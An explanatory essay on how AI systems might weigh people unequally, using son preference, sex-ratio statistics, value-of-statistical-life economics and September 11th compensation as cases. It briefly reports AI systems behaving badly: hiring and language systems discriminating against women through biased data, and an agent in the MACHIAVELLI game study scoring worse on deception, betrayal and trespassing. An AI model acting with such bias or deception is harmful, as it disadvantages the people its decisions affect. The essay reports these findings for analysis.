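# Should AI systems value some people above others? Contested judgements about sons and daughters, workers and brokers

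## What does it mean for a machine to value one person above another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help people screen job applicants, assess borrowers and steer cars, and hospitals may start using them to allocate beds and ventilators. In each case one person's gain can be another's loss, so whoever builds the system has to decide how it compares people. Some societies value sons above daughters, while others consider this unjust. Some people think a financial broker counts for more than a factory worker; others think the opposite, or reject the comparison. These are contested moral judgements, meaning that whole societies, or large groups within them, disagree about them.

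A boy and a girl of the same age with the same illness have done nothing to earn a different ranking. A factory worker and a financial broker hurt in the same crash have jobs with different wages, functions and reputations, which give people many more reasons, good and bad, for putting one above the other.

### Four meanings of "value"

Moral worth is how much a person's life or interests count in themselves, apart from income or usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* entry describes human dignity in these terms, as an unearned worth or status that all humans share equally. Until about 1830–1850, "dignity" mostly meant rank, as Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defined it.

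Instrumental value is a person's usefulness to others. In 2020 Emanuel, Persad and colleagues recommended in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* that tests, protective equipment and intensive care beds go first to front-line health workers and people who keep critical infrastructure running, "not because they are somehow more worthy" but because everyone else's survival depends on them. *On value compatibility*, a paper on the ethics of distributing care in a pandemic, counts transporters, food workers and sanitary workers as essential. By that standard, a worker in a food factory could go ahead of a broker without any claim that the broker's life matters less.

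Pay, or market price, is what others will give for a person's work. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) distinguish moral value, meaning what ought to be promoted in the world, from the value that prices goods in markets. Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction in the eighteenth century, writing that human beings have no price, only a worth that allows no comparison. The broker's higher salary therefore reflects demand for brokers. Emanuel and colleagues report a consensus that wealth should not determine who lives or dies, although they note that in the United States, outside pandemics, ability to pay often restricts treatment.

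Social esteem is a person's standing in the eyes of others. It includes inherited rank and what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called appraisal respect, a favourable view of someone for their merits of character. Esteem need not match pay, since a village teacher can be admired but poorly paid.

People who seem to disagree about one of these may really disagree about another. Suppose a father says that a son is worth more than a daughter because sons support their parents in old age, and his neighbour replies that a girl's life matters just as much. His claim is about usefulness and hers is about moral worth, so both could be right. We can test this by imagining that the father has a secure pension. If he would then lose interest in the sex of his children, his preference is instrumental. If he would still want the boy saved first, he and his neighbour have a real moral disagreement. We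 can test someone who ranks the broker above the worker in the same way, by asking whether the ranking would change if the broker lost his job.

Actual committees have mixed these senses. In 1961 a panel of seven lay people and two physicians chose which patients in Washington state would get long-term kidney dialysis, a new and very scarce treatment. *Ethical Dimensions of Public Health Actions and Policies* recounts that the panel excluded children in favour of heads of households, who might be supporting many children, and gave priority to state residents, whose taxes supported the programme. Supporting a family gives a person instrumental value, while having paid taxes gives them a claim to a return on past contributions. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons, makes an exception for health workers but otherwise rejects ranking patients by their usefulness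 to society, on the ground that such judgements are highly subjective and physicians are poorly equipped to make them.

### A decision rule with weights

The simplest rule that could guide a machine here uses two numbers for each person. The first, p, is the chance that the person survives if the machine takes a given action. The second, w, is the person's weight, the number by which the rule multiplies that person's interests when it compares options. For each available action, the machine adds up w × p over everyone affected, and it chooses the action with the largest sum.

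Suppose that only one of two patients, A and B, can get a ventilator, and that the other will die. With it, A would survive with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.58. If both patients have a weight of 1, treating A scores 0.50 and treating B scores 0.58, so B gets the ventilator. If A's weight is 1.2 instead, treating A scores 1.2 × 0.50 = 0.60, so A gets it. The extra 0.2 is a preference for sons if A is the boy and B the girl, or a ranking of occupations if A is the broker and B the worker.

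Only the ratio between the weights matters, since doubling both changes nothing. At a ratio of 1.2, five people like A count as much as six like B. The choice flips from B to A once the ratio passes 0.58 ÷ 0.50 = 1.16. In a thousand such cases, equal weights would save 580 people on average, while a ratio above 1.16 would save 500. Even a ratio of 1.01, which would leave the choice above unchanged, would decide every case for A when the patients have identical chances.

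This rule can take account of a person's usefulness even if everyone has equal weight. Suppose A is a nurse, and treating her adds one percentage point to the survival chance of each of ten other patients. With every weight at 1, treating A now scores 0.50 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.60, again more than 0.58. The nurse goes first because the sum includes the people she will help. This fits the definition of instrumental value that *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues* takes from Emanuel and Persad, in which it is "not an independent value" and serves to realise the others. An observer who sees only that the machine chose A therefore cannot tell whether it gave A a higher weight or counted a benefit to somebody else.

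Giving people equal weight is itself a moral view. A supporter of son preference rejects it outright, and people who believe firmly in equality may reject it too. Under equal weights, B gets the ventilator every time and A has no chance of getting it. Someone who thinks equality means an equal chance would toss a coin instead, even though average survival would then be 0.54 rather than 0.58. Emanuel and colleagues list a lottery among the ways of treating people equally, but they confine it to patients with similar prognoses and put saving the most lives first.

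Emanuel and colleagues also allow for counting years of life, which can reverse the result. If A would live another 40 years and B another 30, and every year counts equally, A scores 0.50 × 40 = 20 expected years and B scores 17.4. In *Pandemic Justice*, the philosopher Rhodes objects that the framework's values (maximising benefits, equality, instrumental value and priority to the worst off) are inconsistent. The values do conflict in cases like this one. Emanuel and colleagues accept that no single value is enough, so they have to decide which values take priority before ranking patients.

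### How a weight gets into a machine

Someone can write the preference into the machine as a rule. The dialysis panel's preference for heads of households would take one line of code. *Whom Should Be Saved?* proposes a triage framework in fuzzy logic, a technique for rules that deal in degrees such as "fairly likely to survive". It warns that weighing a patient's dependents may turn into a judgement of social worth. For a system that works in language, the rule can be a paragraph of English. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes "ethical prompting", in which the designer instructs the model to be altruistic, tell no lies and harm nobody.

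A machine can also learn weights from people's judgements. Swoboda and Lauwaert discuss an "artificial conscience", a language model that researchers train on everyday situations labelled according to people's moral intuitions. It gives each possible action a score for immorality. In their illustration, putting a book back on a shop's shelf gets −1 and smuggling it out gets +2. A second program is learning to win a game. A higher immorality score lowers its expected reward for an action, so it picks that action less often. Nobody writes a weight for girls or factory workers into such a system, but if the people who label the situations judge harm to a girl more leniently than the same harm to a boy, the scores can reproduce the difference.

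Finally, a machine can learn to value one person above another from records of what people have done, or from a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. For example, spending on care may stand in for need of care. Hiring algorithms typically take their criteria from training data, according to Revista IDEES, and can discriminate if that data is biased. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite language systems that learned to associate certain jobs with gender stereotypes and then made predictions that disadvantaged women.

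The rule takes a different form in each setting. In a collision or an intensive care unit, p is a chance of survival. In compensation, the machine sets a sum of money, and a formula that uses lost earnings will award more for the broker's death than for the worker's, even though it has no variable for worth. In hiring, an interview or a job is at stake. A chatbot that gives advice allocates nothing itself, but a parent who can afford only one set of school fees may ask it which child's to pay, and an answer that leans toward the son has the same direction as a weight above 1.

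Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can acquire values by all of these routes because developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text's actual continuation more probable. The text includes obituaries, job advertisements and family quarrels as well as textbooks, so a model that learns to predict it well will also learn how its writers talk about sons, daughters, workers and brokers.

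A pretrained model continues text, so developers tune it to behave like an assistant. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score well. Another method, Constitutional AI, replaces much of the human rating with a written list of principles. According to the Benton Institute's *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*, developers must choose at each step whose values the system will respect. The outcome can be lopsided, as in a study described in Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), where language models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of people elsewhere.

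### Is the machine neutral?

The neutrality thesis is an old objection to speaking of values in machines at all. It holds that only the use of a tool is good or bad, since the same knife can peel an orange or kill someone. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view at length in 2014, and Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs his argument. If artefacts contain values in any non-trivial sense, Pitt argues, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts. Since people cannot do this, he concludes that artefacts contain values only trivially or not at all. His example is a set of bridges on Long Island. On a well-known but disputed account, the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them Black passengers. Pitt asks where the racism is on the blueprint, since he can find only a number for the height.

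Miller denies both premises. Values can be present when nobody notices them. Bars across a city bench keep homeless people from lying down, and they are more effective because most passers-by never think about them. Investigators can also find values in an object. An object embodies a value if it needs some physical feature to perform a value-laden function and that feature has no other reasonable justification. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves to rank some states of affairs above others, which includes a weight of 1.2.

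Pitt ties values to decisions and points out that a bridge decides nothing. Swoboda and Lauwaert use his own account to reply that an artificial agent chooses among options. They require more than good behaviour, since a cash machine gives honest balances without any representation of honesty. Their evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which researchers had labelled the players' actions for harms such as killing and stealing. An agent with an artificial conscience behaved better than one without in ten categories and worse in three (deception, betrayal and trespassing). The experiment shows that designers can shift how a machine ranks its options, mostly in the direction they intend. Pitt could still reply that the endorsement belongs to the people who labelled the actions.

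That reply changes little about the allocation of ventilators. Gabriel and Ghazavi make the more practical point that any technology used at scale makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. If a program keeps choosing A at 0.50 over B at 0.58, with no benefit to third parties, its choices give A at least 1.16 times the weight of B, wherever one locates the value.

AI companies use the word "neutral" in other ways. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that many tell the public their models are neutral or that they are working to make them so, and that xAI describes Grok as "politically neutral". The paper itself examines whether a system serves its user's goals or its manufacturer's. A chatbot could be neutral in that sense and still help a father favour his son.

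### Disagreement and moral truth

Surveys can show that societies disagree about such weights, but the claim that no side is right is a form of moral relativism, a philosophical position that surveys cannot establish. In the nineteenth century, Frederick Douglass and Sojourner Truth denounced the oppression of Black people in a republic that professed equality, and many Americans disagreed with them. Few people today conclude from that disagreement that neither side was right.

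Agreement doesn't settle a moral question any more than disagreement does. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise the possibility that a whole society is morally mistaken, and ask how it could keep its blind spots out of the AI systems it builds. They cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who holds that certain institutions and social practices reduce the risk of systematic error, and they concede that the question only arises on theories of ethics that allow for moral error. Even if moral error is possible, a survey only of whom people prefer will mix disagreements about moral worth with disagreements about pensions, wages and who will look after whom.

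## How much do societies disagree about the value of sons and daughters?

Son preference means valuing sons above daughters, in stated attitudes or in practices such as sex selection and unequal care. Its extent is easier to measure than that of most moral disagreements because it shows up in birth and death records as well as in surveys. It is harder to establish whether the parents who practise it think girls matter less.

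### Boys and girls at birth

Boys slightly outnumber girls at birth everywhere. The natural range is 105–107 boys per 100 girls, according to *India’s mixed progress on improving its skewed sex ratio at birth* (2022), from CEDA at India's Ashoka University. Couples who keep having children until they get a boy don't change this ratio, because each new baby is about as likely to be a girl as the last one was. If a country records well over 107, either some families are aborting female fetuses or choosing the sex before pregnancy, or some girls are dying or being hidden before anyone registers them.

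China's 2020 census recorded 111.3 boys born for every 100 girls, down 6.8 from the previous census, according to China Daily (2021). Particle News, a news aggregator, attributes a figure of 111.7 for 2024 to China's National Health Commission, and if that is right, the improvement has stopped. Vietnam's ratio peaked at 114.8 in 2018 and fell to 110 in 2025, according to a draft government plan described in The Straits Times' *Vietnam targets natural sex ratio at birth by 2035*. For India, NDTV reports an official survey figure of 918 girls per 1,000 boys in 2022–24, or about 109 boys per 100 girls. In Azerbaijan, girls made up 46.9% of the 95,900 babies born in 2025, according to Azadliq's *Azərbaycan qadının siyasətdə yeri*, which works out at about 113. South Korea's ratio was 116 in the 1990s, but Peoples Gazette's *South Koreans gave birth to fewer male babies in 2020* (2021) reports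 104.9 for 2020, the lowest since the statistics agency's series began in 1990.

| Country | Period | Boys per 100 girls | Expected girls not born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 2025 | 113 | 7.2% |
| China | 2020 | 111.3 | 5.7% |
| Vietnam | 2025 | 110 | 4.5% |
| India | 2022–24 | 109 | 3.6% |
| South Korea | 2020 | 104.9 | none |

The last column assumes a natural ratio of 105 boys per 100 girls. At that ratio, we would expect 110 ÷ 1.05 = 104.8 girls for every 110 boys in Vietnam. Only 100 were born, so 4.8 are missing, or 4.5% of those expected. Even in Azerbaijan, about thirteen of every fourteen expected girls were born, and most families did not select for sex. We can't tell from the ratio how many would have liked to, since parents whose first child is a boy may have no reason to intervene.

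### Counting missing women

The phrase "missing women" goes back to the economist Amartya Sen's 1990 essay in The New York Review of Books, "More Than 100 Million Women Are Missing". Sen blamed the neglect of women and girls in health care, nutrition and education. The essay did not mention abortion, as Douthat (2011) points out in *160 Million and Counting*, although prenatal scanning had begun to spread in Asia by then.

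Sen compared the number of women alive with the number there would be if both sexes got similar care. The sum needs the number of men, the number of women, and a benchmark ratio from somewhere that treats women better:

missing women = men × benchmark ratio − women

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* gives 717.22 million males and 688.23 million females. Green Left's *100 Million women are missing*, which quotes Sen, lists possible benchmarks from around the time of his essay. By Latin America's ratio of 100 women per 100 men, China is missing 29 million women. The estimate is 37.6 million with sub-Saharan Africa's ratio of 101.2, and 50.5 million with the ratio of 103 in Kerala, a state in southern India. Each additional woman per 100 men in the benchmark adds about 7 million to the estimate.

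Kerala's high ratio of women to men suggests that poverty alone does not explain the shortage of women in the rest of India. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books replying to Sen, women in Kerala lived to 68 on average and men to 64, and the women were better educated than those elsewhere in the country. Kerala is an imperfect benchmark, though, because many of its men work abroad, which also raises the ratio.

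Demographers now estimate the total from births and deaths instead. They count the girls missing at birth each year, as in the table above, and add excess female mortality, which The Hindu defines as the difference between observed and expected mortality of girls. The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) put the cumulative total at 142.6 million in 2020, up from 61 million in 1970, The Wire reports, with 72.3 million in China and 45.8 million in India. The world's population also roughly doubled over that period, so the missing women grew only slightly as a share of it. UNFPA's figure for China is well above the three estimates two paragraphs above. Adding 72.3 million women to China's 2020 census count would give the country about 105 women for every 100 men. The total therefore depends heavily on how long demographers think women would live if families and hospitals treated them equally.

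The trend is better for living girls than for births. Infant mortality in India was historically higher for girls, but by 2020 it was 28 per 1,000 for both sexes, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Women and Men in India 2023*. Some neglect of girls may remain, because slightly more boys than girls die in infancy when both get the same care. In China, the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Monitoring Report of Outline for Women's Development in China (2021-2030)* gives a primary enrolment rate of 99.9% for both girls and boys in 2024. Yet girls were only 47% of pupils in compulsory education. Since almost all girls enrol, the shortage dates from before school age.

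### Why parents want sons

In much of East and South Asia, parents traditionally lived with a son in old age, while a daughter joined her husband's family and looked after his parents. Korean eldest sons were also supposed to continue the lineage and perform the ancestral rites, according to The Korea Times' *Why Koreans increasingly prefer daughters over sons* (2026). Sons also inherited most of the property. A woman interviewed by The World (2016) had four children only because she thought she needed a son, and the pressure came from her own mother. In India, a bride's parents often pay the groom's family a dowry, although this is illegal, so a daughter can cost her parents a large sum and a son can bring one in.

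These customs are much older than the skewed birth ratios. UNFPA China attributes the skew to son preference combined with sex-selection technology and low fertility, and Vietnam's health ministry gives a similar list. Low fertility matters because couples with fewer children are more likely to have no son. If 100 of every 205 babies are girls, a couple with four children has a 6% chance of having no son. With two children the chance is 24%, and with one it is 49%. Parents who want a son exactly as much as their grandparents did are therefore far more likely to face having none, and since the 1980s they have been able to use scans to select for one.

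Economic development does not reliably make the ratio of girls to boys more equal. Maharashtra, one of India's richer and more urban states, had only 899 girls per 1,000 boys in 2022–24, and the ratio was lower in its cities (885) than in its villages (910), according to NDTV.

### Do these parents believe that girls are worth less?

Birth order gives one reason to doubt it. In South Korea in the 1990s there were 200 boys per 100 girls among third children and 250 among fourth children, according to The Asia Business Daily, which attributes this to couples trying again for a son. Trying again cannot produce such ratios unless couples also select by sex. Among third children, nearly half the girls expected at the natural ratio were missing. Since the national average was 116, earlier births must have been far less skewed. Many couples evidently accepted a first daughter and intervened only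 when they still had no son, as we would expect if they needed one son for a particular role. Someone who thought any boy worth more than any girl would have a reason to select from the first pregnancy, though the cost and distress of an abortion might make even that person wait.

Family pressure further complicates the inference. Sen's later work describes both cooperation and discrimination within the household, so a birth may reflect a grandmother's wishes more than the mother's. People may also act on what they think their neighbours believe. When CRRC-Georgia's *Gender Equality Attitudes Survey in Georgia, 2024* asked which sex most people in the respondent's community would want for an only child, 38% answered a boy and 1% a girl. A couple with no preference of their own could still select a son if they expected everyone around them to favour boys.

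Some parents come to regret favouring sons. The Korea Times' *Koreans’ preference for sons plummets as more say they want daughters* (2025) describes a mother in her eighties who adored her only son but, since a stroke, has depended on the daughter she slighted. The son rarely visits, and the mother often apologises to her daughter for not having taken better care of her. This is only one family, and her regret could be remorse at having been unjust, disappointment that favouring her son did not lead him to look after her, or some of each.

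Incentives explain much of the unequal treatment of sons and daughters, but they don't make it harmless. A family that feeds or treats a daughter less well because her brother will support them in old age gives her interests less weight, whatever the parents believe about her worth. Excess deaths among girls are therefore stronger evidence of unequal weights than skewed birth ratios are. Prenatal selection decides which child will exist, and people who disagree about the moral status of a fetus will disagree about whether it wrongs anyone. It is also weak evidence of what the same parents would do if a living son and a living daughter needed the same ventilator.

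### South Korea's reversal

South Korea roughly matches the secure pension case imagined in the first section. *Correlates of Contemporary Gender Preference for Children in South Korea* reports that 47.7% of Koreans agreed that sons were necessary in 1985, but only 5.7% did in 2015. The Economist article *The fairer sex* (2025) reports nearly the same fall among women, but dates its end to 2003.

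Then the preference reversed. The Korea Times reports that 58% of Koreans preferred sons and 10% daughters in 1992, whereas 15% preferred sons and 28% daughters in a 2024 Gallup International survey, the highest share for daughters in any of 44 countries. These numbers depend on how the question is worded. Gallup International asked people to suppose they could have only one child and offered the answer that gender is irrelevant, which more than half of Koreans presumably chose. A 2017 national survey asked only whether people would prefer a boy or a girl, and 47.5% said a girl.

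Older Koreans have changed their minds too. In a Korea Research survey of 1,000 adults in April 2026, 62% thought a family should have at least one daughter, and 35% thought it should have at least one son. Among people aged 70 and over, the figures were 73% and 50%. This group was keener on having both sons and daughters, and the gap between its two figures was slightly smaller (23 points against 27), although The Korea Times describes the preference for daughters as more pronounced among the old. But they still favoured daughters, and theirs is the generation that was having children when the birth ratio was badly skewed towards boys.

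People now give much the same reasons for wanting daughters as they once gave for wanting sons. Fewer parents expect a son to support them, inheritance law treats the sexes equally, and daughters stay closer to their parents after marriage. Many older Koreans say a daughter would be the first to come if they fell seriously ill. This suggests that much of the earlier preference for sons was instrumental and shifted as family roles changed. The evidence is weaker than a controlled test would provide, because women's employment, household structure and the law all changed in the same decades. An AI system that learned how much to value sons and daughters from Korean opinion could have favoured sons in 1992 and daughters in 2024, although their moral worth had not changed.

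The old preference for sons still has effects after the preference itself has faded. KIHASA's *19.6% More Unmarried Men than Women in Korea as of 2021* (2024), from a Korean state research institute, traces a surplus of unmarried men to about thirty years of skewed sex ratios at birth, starting in 1970. The surplus is worst in the southeastern provinces of North and South Gyeongsang, where the ratio was most unbalanced.

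### Disagreement inside other countries

Japan moved in the same direction earlier. *The fairer sex* reports that among married couples who wanted only one child, 48.5% preferred a daughter in 1982 and 75% in 2002. The article also cites birth ratios as low as 100 or 101 boys per 100 girls in parts of the Caribbean and sub-Saharan Africa as a possible sign of preference for girls. That evidence is doubtful, because researchers have long found naturally lower ratios in populations of African descent.

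Rating Group, Gallup International's Ukrainian partner, reports that 64% of people worldwide, on average, have no preference between boys and girls. India, the Philippines and Ecuador lean most towards boys. The Philippines also ranks near the top for preferring girls, at 26%, so Filipinos seem to differ from other nations mainly in being more likely to have a preference.

More Americans preferred boys than girls in all ten Gallup polls between 1941 and 2011, by 11 points on average, mainly because of men's answers. *Oh, Boy* (Lyons) reports that 45% of American men wanted a boy in 2003 and 19% wanted a girl. In a 2023 YouGov poll, the gap was only four points and 56% had no preference (Malay Mail, 2025). Despite the preference for boys, the American sex ratio at birth stayed close to the natural level throughout. People in a country can express a clear preference in surveys but hardly act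 on it, presumably because less depends on having a son there.

Officials in Azerbaijan disagree in public about what causes the preference for sons. Vesti.az's *Та, кто откроет дверь* describes a parliamentary debate in May 2026 in which the deputy Gudrat Hasanguliyev argued that public education would not work without serious economic reform. Bahar Muradova, who heads the state committee on family affairs, attributed the preference to social and moral attitudes rooted in family thinking. She defended girls on instrumental grounds, saying that society needs them as much as boys.

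### Bans, and the case for parental choice

Several of the countries where sex selection is common forbid it. India has had a law against prenatal sex testing since 1994, the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act (Royal Patiala, *Gender Balance on See-saw*). Vietnamese doctors may not disclose the sex of a fetus except to help diagnose or treat a disease on the health ministry's list (Tuoi Tre News, *In Vietnam, revealing fetal gender is illegal except in these cases*, 2026). Yet by one estimate, over 40,000 girls are missing at birth each year in Vietnam alone (Tuoi Tre News, *More than 40,000 girls never born each year due to sex selection*, 2026).

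It is hard to tell how much the bans achieve. According to Factly, India registered 903 girls per 1,000 boys born in 2007, 877 in 2016 and 928 in 2023, and the Act was in force the whole time. Stricter enforcement may explain part of the recovery, but Singh's *Alarming drop* reports that the ratio in Haryana, a northern state, fell back to 910 in 2024, its lowest in eight years. In South Korea, births had been close to the natural ratio for years when the Constitutional Court struck down its disclosure ban in 2024.

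Some liberal philosophers, including John Harris and Julian Savulescu, have defended sex selection as part of reproductive freedom. They argue that the state should leave decisions about having children to the people who will raise them unless it can show that those decisions harm somebody. A daughter who was never conceived is not a victim, and sorting sperm or selecting embryos avoids abortion, though people who give embryos full moral status will object to embryo selection. Critics answer that the harm falls on other people. Vietnam's health ministry warns that a lasting surplus of men could lead to trouble in the marriage market, gender-based violence and trafficking in women and girls. No single couple causes these harms, so each can choose reasonably and still contribute to a result that most of them would reject. This argument does not appeal to moral worth, and it supports limits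 only where births are skewed or likely to become so.

Defenders of sex selection also point to couples who want one child of each sex and rank neither above the other. A clinic could restrict selection to such "family balancing". That would probably be harmless in the United States, where the wish for one of each is now the most visible preference. In South Korea in the 1990s, the same rule would have permitted much of the selection of sons, because the ratio of boys to girls was most skewed among third and fourth children, and a couple with two daughters who selected a son would have counted as balancing their family.

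Another defence of sex selection is that it can protect mothers and unwanted girls. A woman without a son may face contempt or worse from her in-laws, and a daughter born to a family that wanted a boy may get less food and medicine. Banning selection removes neither danger, and may add another if women turn to unsafe providers. Two women in Azerbaijan died in 2025 after attempts at sex-selective abortion, which tends to happen late in pregnancy because the sex has to be visible first. Opponents reply that a choice made under such pressure is hardly free, and that legal selection would give in-laws one more thing to demand. Both sides could accept pensions, equal inheritance and an end to dowry as remedies, since these reduce the pressure to have sons.

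Many critics object to selecting against girls mainly because they think it implies that every living girl counts for less. Defenders answer that parents' motives vary too much for the act to have one meaning. Asia News Network's *Every parent needs a daughter* describes expectant parents in South Korea who now hope that a scan showing a boy is wrong. Critics who oppose selection because of what it implies about girls should also oppose selecting against these boys, unless a history of subordination makes the message about girls worse. Critics who worry only about a surplus of men would not have that reason to object.

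## When do institutions value a broker's life above a factory worker's?

Officials have at times ranked people by their pay or job when governments decided how much to spend on safety, when compensation funds and courts decided how much to pay for a death, and when hospitals had too few machines for their patients. They usually denied that they were judging anyone's worth. Whether that denial is fair depends on what they used the ranking for.

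### Putting a price on a small risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. *The Use of Average Damages*, from the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, though nobody knows in advance whose. The VSL is then $1 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation stresses that this figure values reductions in risk and does not value life as such.

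Richer people will usually pay more for the same reduction because they have more to spend. Economists adjust for this with a formula:

VSL of B = VSL of A × (income of B ÷ income of A)^η

The exponent η (eta), called the income elasticity, measures how strongly the value of a statistical life (VSL) varies with income. Suppose the broker's VSL is $10 million and the factory worker earns a quarter of the broker's pay. A new ventilation system would cut each worker's annual risk of death by one in 100,000 and cost $40 per worker per year, or $4 million per life saved.

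| η | VSL used for the worker | What the cut is worth to each worker | Does the system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.5 million | $25 | No |
| 0.5 | $5 million | $50 | Yes |
| 0 (uniform value) | $10 million | $100 | Yes |

The answer changes at an η of about 0.66, which lies between two values that the U.S. Department of Transportation has used for another purpose, updating its VSL as national income grew. The department adopted an elasticity of 0.55 in 2008 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2011), and its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* raised this to 1.0 in 2013. Applied to the broker and the worker, an elasticity of 0.55 would give the worker a VSL of about $4.7 million and the ventilation would be approved, but at 1.0 it would be rejected.

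The best case for the lower value applies when the workers bear the cost themselves through lower wages. At η = 1, each of them then pays $40 for something worth $25 to them, when they would rather spend the money on rent, food or a cheaper way of staying alive. A regulator who makes them buy the system because a broker would have bought it overrides their judgement about their own lives. This argument rests on respecting everyone's choices equally, so it does not imply unequal moral worth.

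The argument is much weaker when the factory's owners or the taxpayers pay. The workers would then get the protection for free, and their inability to outbid a broker for it is a poor reason to withhold it. At η = 1, each worker would still prefer $40 in cash, as an economist could reply, but regulators who reject a safety measure seldom hand out the cash instead.

A low bid may reflect someone's budget more than how much they want to live. If an extra dollar matters four times as much to a person with a quarter of the income, the worker's $2.5 million should count as $10 million, the same as the broker's figure. The IPCC points out that using one average value for everyone amounts to weighting people's money in this way, and that such weights are broadly consistent with how governments redistribute income. One can therefore derive a uniform value from willingness to pay without assuming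 that people have equal worth.

### One value for a whole country

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets a single value for preventing a death, currently $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Preventing a death at a level crossing outside a factory counts for as much as preventing one on a road used by commuting brokers. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with both prices and real incomes. The department therefore raises the value for everyone as the country grows richer, but doesn't adjust it for differences in wealth between Americans alive at the same time.

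The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that uniform values can force poor people to buy more protection than they want. This is the ventilation argument again, and it is strong when the people protected pay for the protection, but agencies often can't tell who will end up paying. Income-adjusted values would also lead to ugly planning decisions. If two routes for a new highway would each kill one resident a year, the route through the poorer district would look cheaper, and planners who relied on these values would keep choosing it.

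### The climate panel's fifteen to one

In 1995 a group of economists writing for the IPCC assigned different values to lives around the world. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that they valued lives in the richest countries at $1.5 million and lives in some poorer ones at $100,000. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory" in a letter that the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, later reproduced. Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, told The Independent (1995) that they were "ludicrous". At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere vetoed the summary of the economists' chapter and asked for a common value, preferably the higher one.

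The chapter's lead author, the economist David Pearce, refused to revise it. He accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said the IPCC had not asked for one and that nothing in science justified using the rich countries' figure everywhere. His opponents thought the choice would affect policy. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute said the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of the world's output, and the cost of preventing it at more than 2%. On those numbers, governments had little reason to act. Pearce denied that his work was a case for inaction.

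The two sides also disagreed about how much the values mattered. David Pearce said that averaging them would barely alter the overall conclusions. According to Times Higher Education, however, the redrafted summary said that valuing all lives equally would have reversed the conclusion. Both statements can be true if they refer to different common values. Suppose warming kills one person in a rich country and nine in poor ones. If the deaths are valued at $1.5 million and $100,000 each, respectively, the total cost is $2.4 million, of which the poor countries bear 37.5%. If every death is valued at the average of $240,000, the total is unchanged, but the poor countries' share rises to 90%. If every death is valued at $1.5 million, the total rises to $15 million. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, in the wording that governments eventually accepted, makes the same point about the two kinds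 of common value. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives across countries.

David Pearce's main objection to equal values was that "We would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving", as he told Times Higher Education. This is a serious worry for a poor country's own budget. A government that built roads and clinics to the safety standard of a country fifteen times richer would have little left for schools. The objection is less persuasive for climate change, because rich countries have produced much of the pollution and can pay to reduce it. The amount a poor farmer would pay to escape a flood is little guide to what other people owe him for making floods worse. Meyer added that, in valuing future deaths, the chapter assumed poor countries would stay poor, although other IPCC work assumed they would grow richer.

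In its next assessment, the IPCC reported that many analysts found it unacceptable to use different values for a policy that the international community decides together. They used an average instead, which one team put at about $1 million, and left national decisions to be handled separately. This distinction is reasonable. An estimate of what people in a poor country will pay for safety doesn't imply that their lives matter less. But if someone uses such estimates to add up deaths around the world and decide how much warming to accept, the estimates become weights on people's lives, and one death in the richest countries counts as much as fifteen in the poorest.

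### Compensation after September 11th

Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Families who claimed from it gave up their right to sue for damages. The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the fund. *Final Report*, by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, records just over $7 billion in awards. Awards for a death averaged about $2.1 million and ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million.

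For most awards, the staff took the victim's past earnings, subtracted tax and the share the victim would have spent on themselves, and projected the rest over a normal working life. They added $250,000 for the death itself, plus $100,000 each for a spouse and any dependants, then deducted life insurance and other benefits the family had received because of the death. The standard formula counted earnings above $231,000 a year as $231,000, although Feinberg could make exceptions and often did.

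Dividing the report's totals by the number of deaths gives these averages:

| Victim's occupation | Deaths | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, banking, insurance, accounting | 1,669 | $2.46 million |
| Fire department | 342 | $1.64 million |
| Construction | 55 | $1.53 million |
| Restaurant and food work | 97 | $1.35 million |
| Maintenance and cleaning | 28 | $1.35 million |
| Homemakers | 4 | $0.89 million |

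The awards varied much less than the victims' incomes. Families of the eight victims who had earned $4 million or more a year received $6.4 million on average. This was about six times the average award to families of victims who had earned less than $25,000, though the higher earners had made at least 160 times as much.

The best defence of the differences is that the fund was replacing income. A broker's children lose more money than a cleaner's children when their parent dies, and they may need a larger sum to stay in their home. The deductions, which averaged about $856,000 per death, support this reading. A family that received life insurance got less from the fund because its shortfall was smaller, not because the person who died was worth less. The fund paid equal sums for the loss of the person, as distinct from the lost pay, because its officials could not justify saying that one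 victim or family had suffered more than another.

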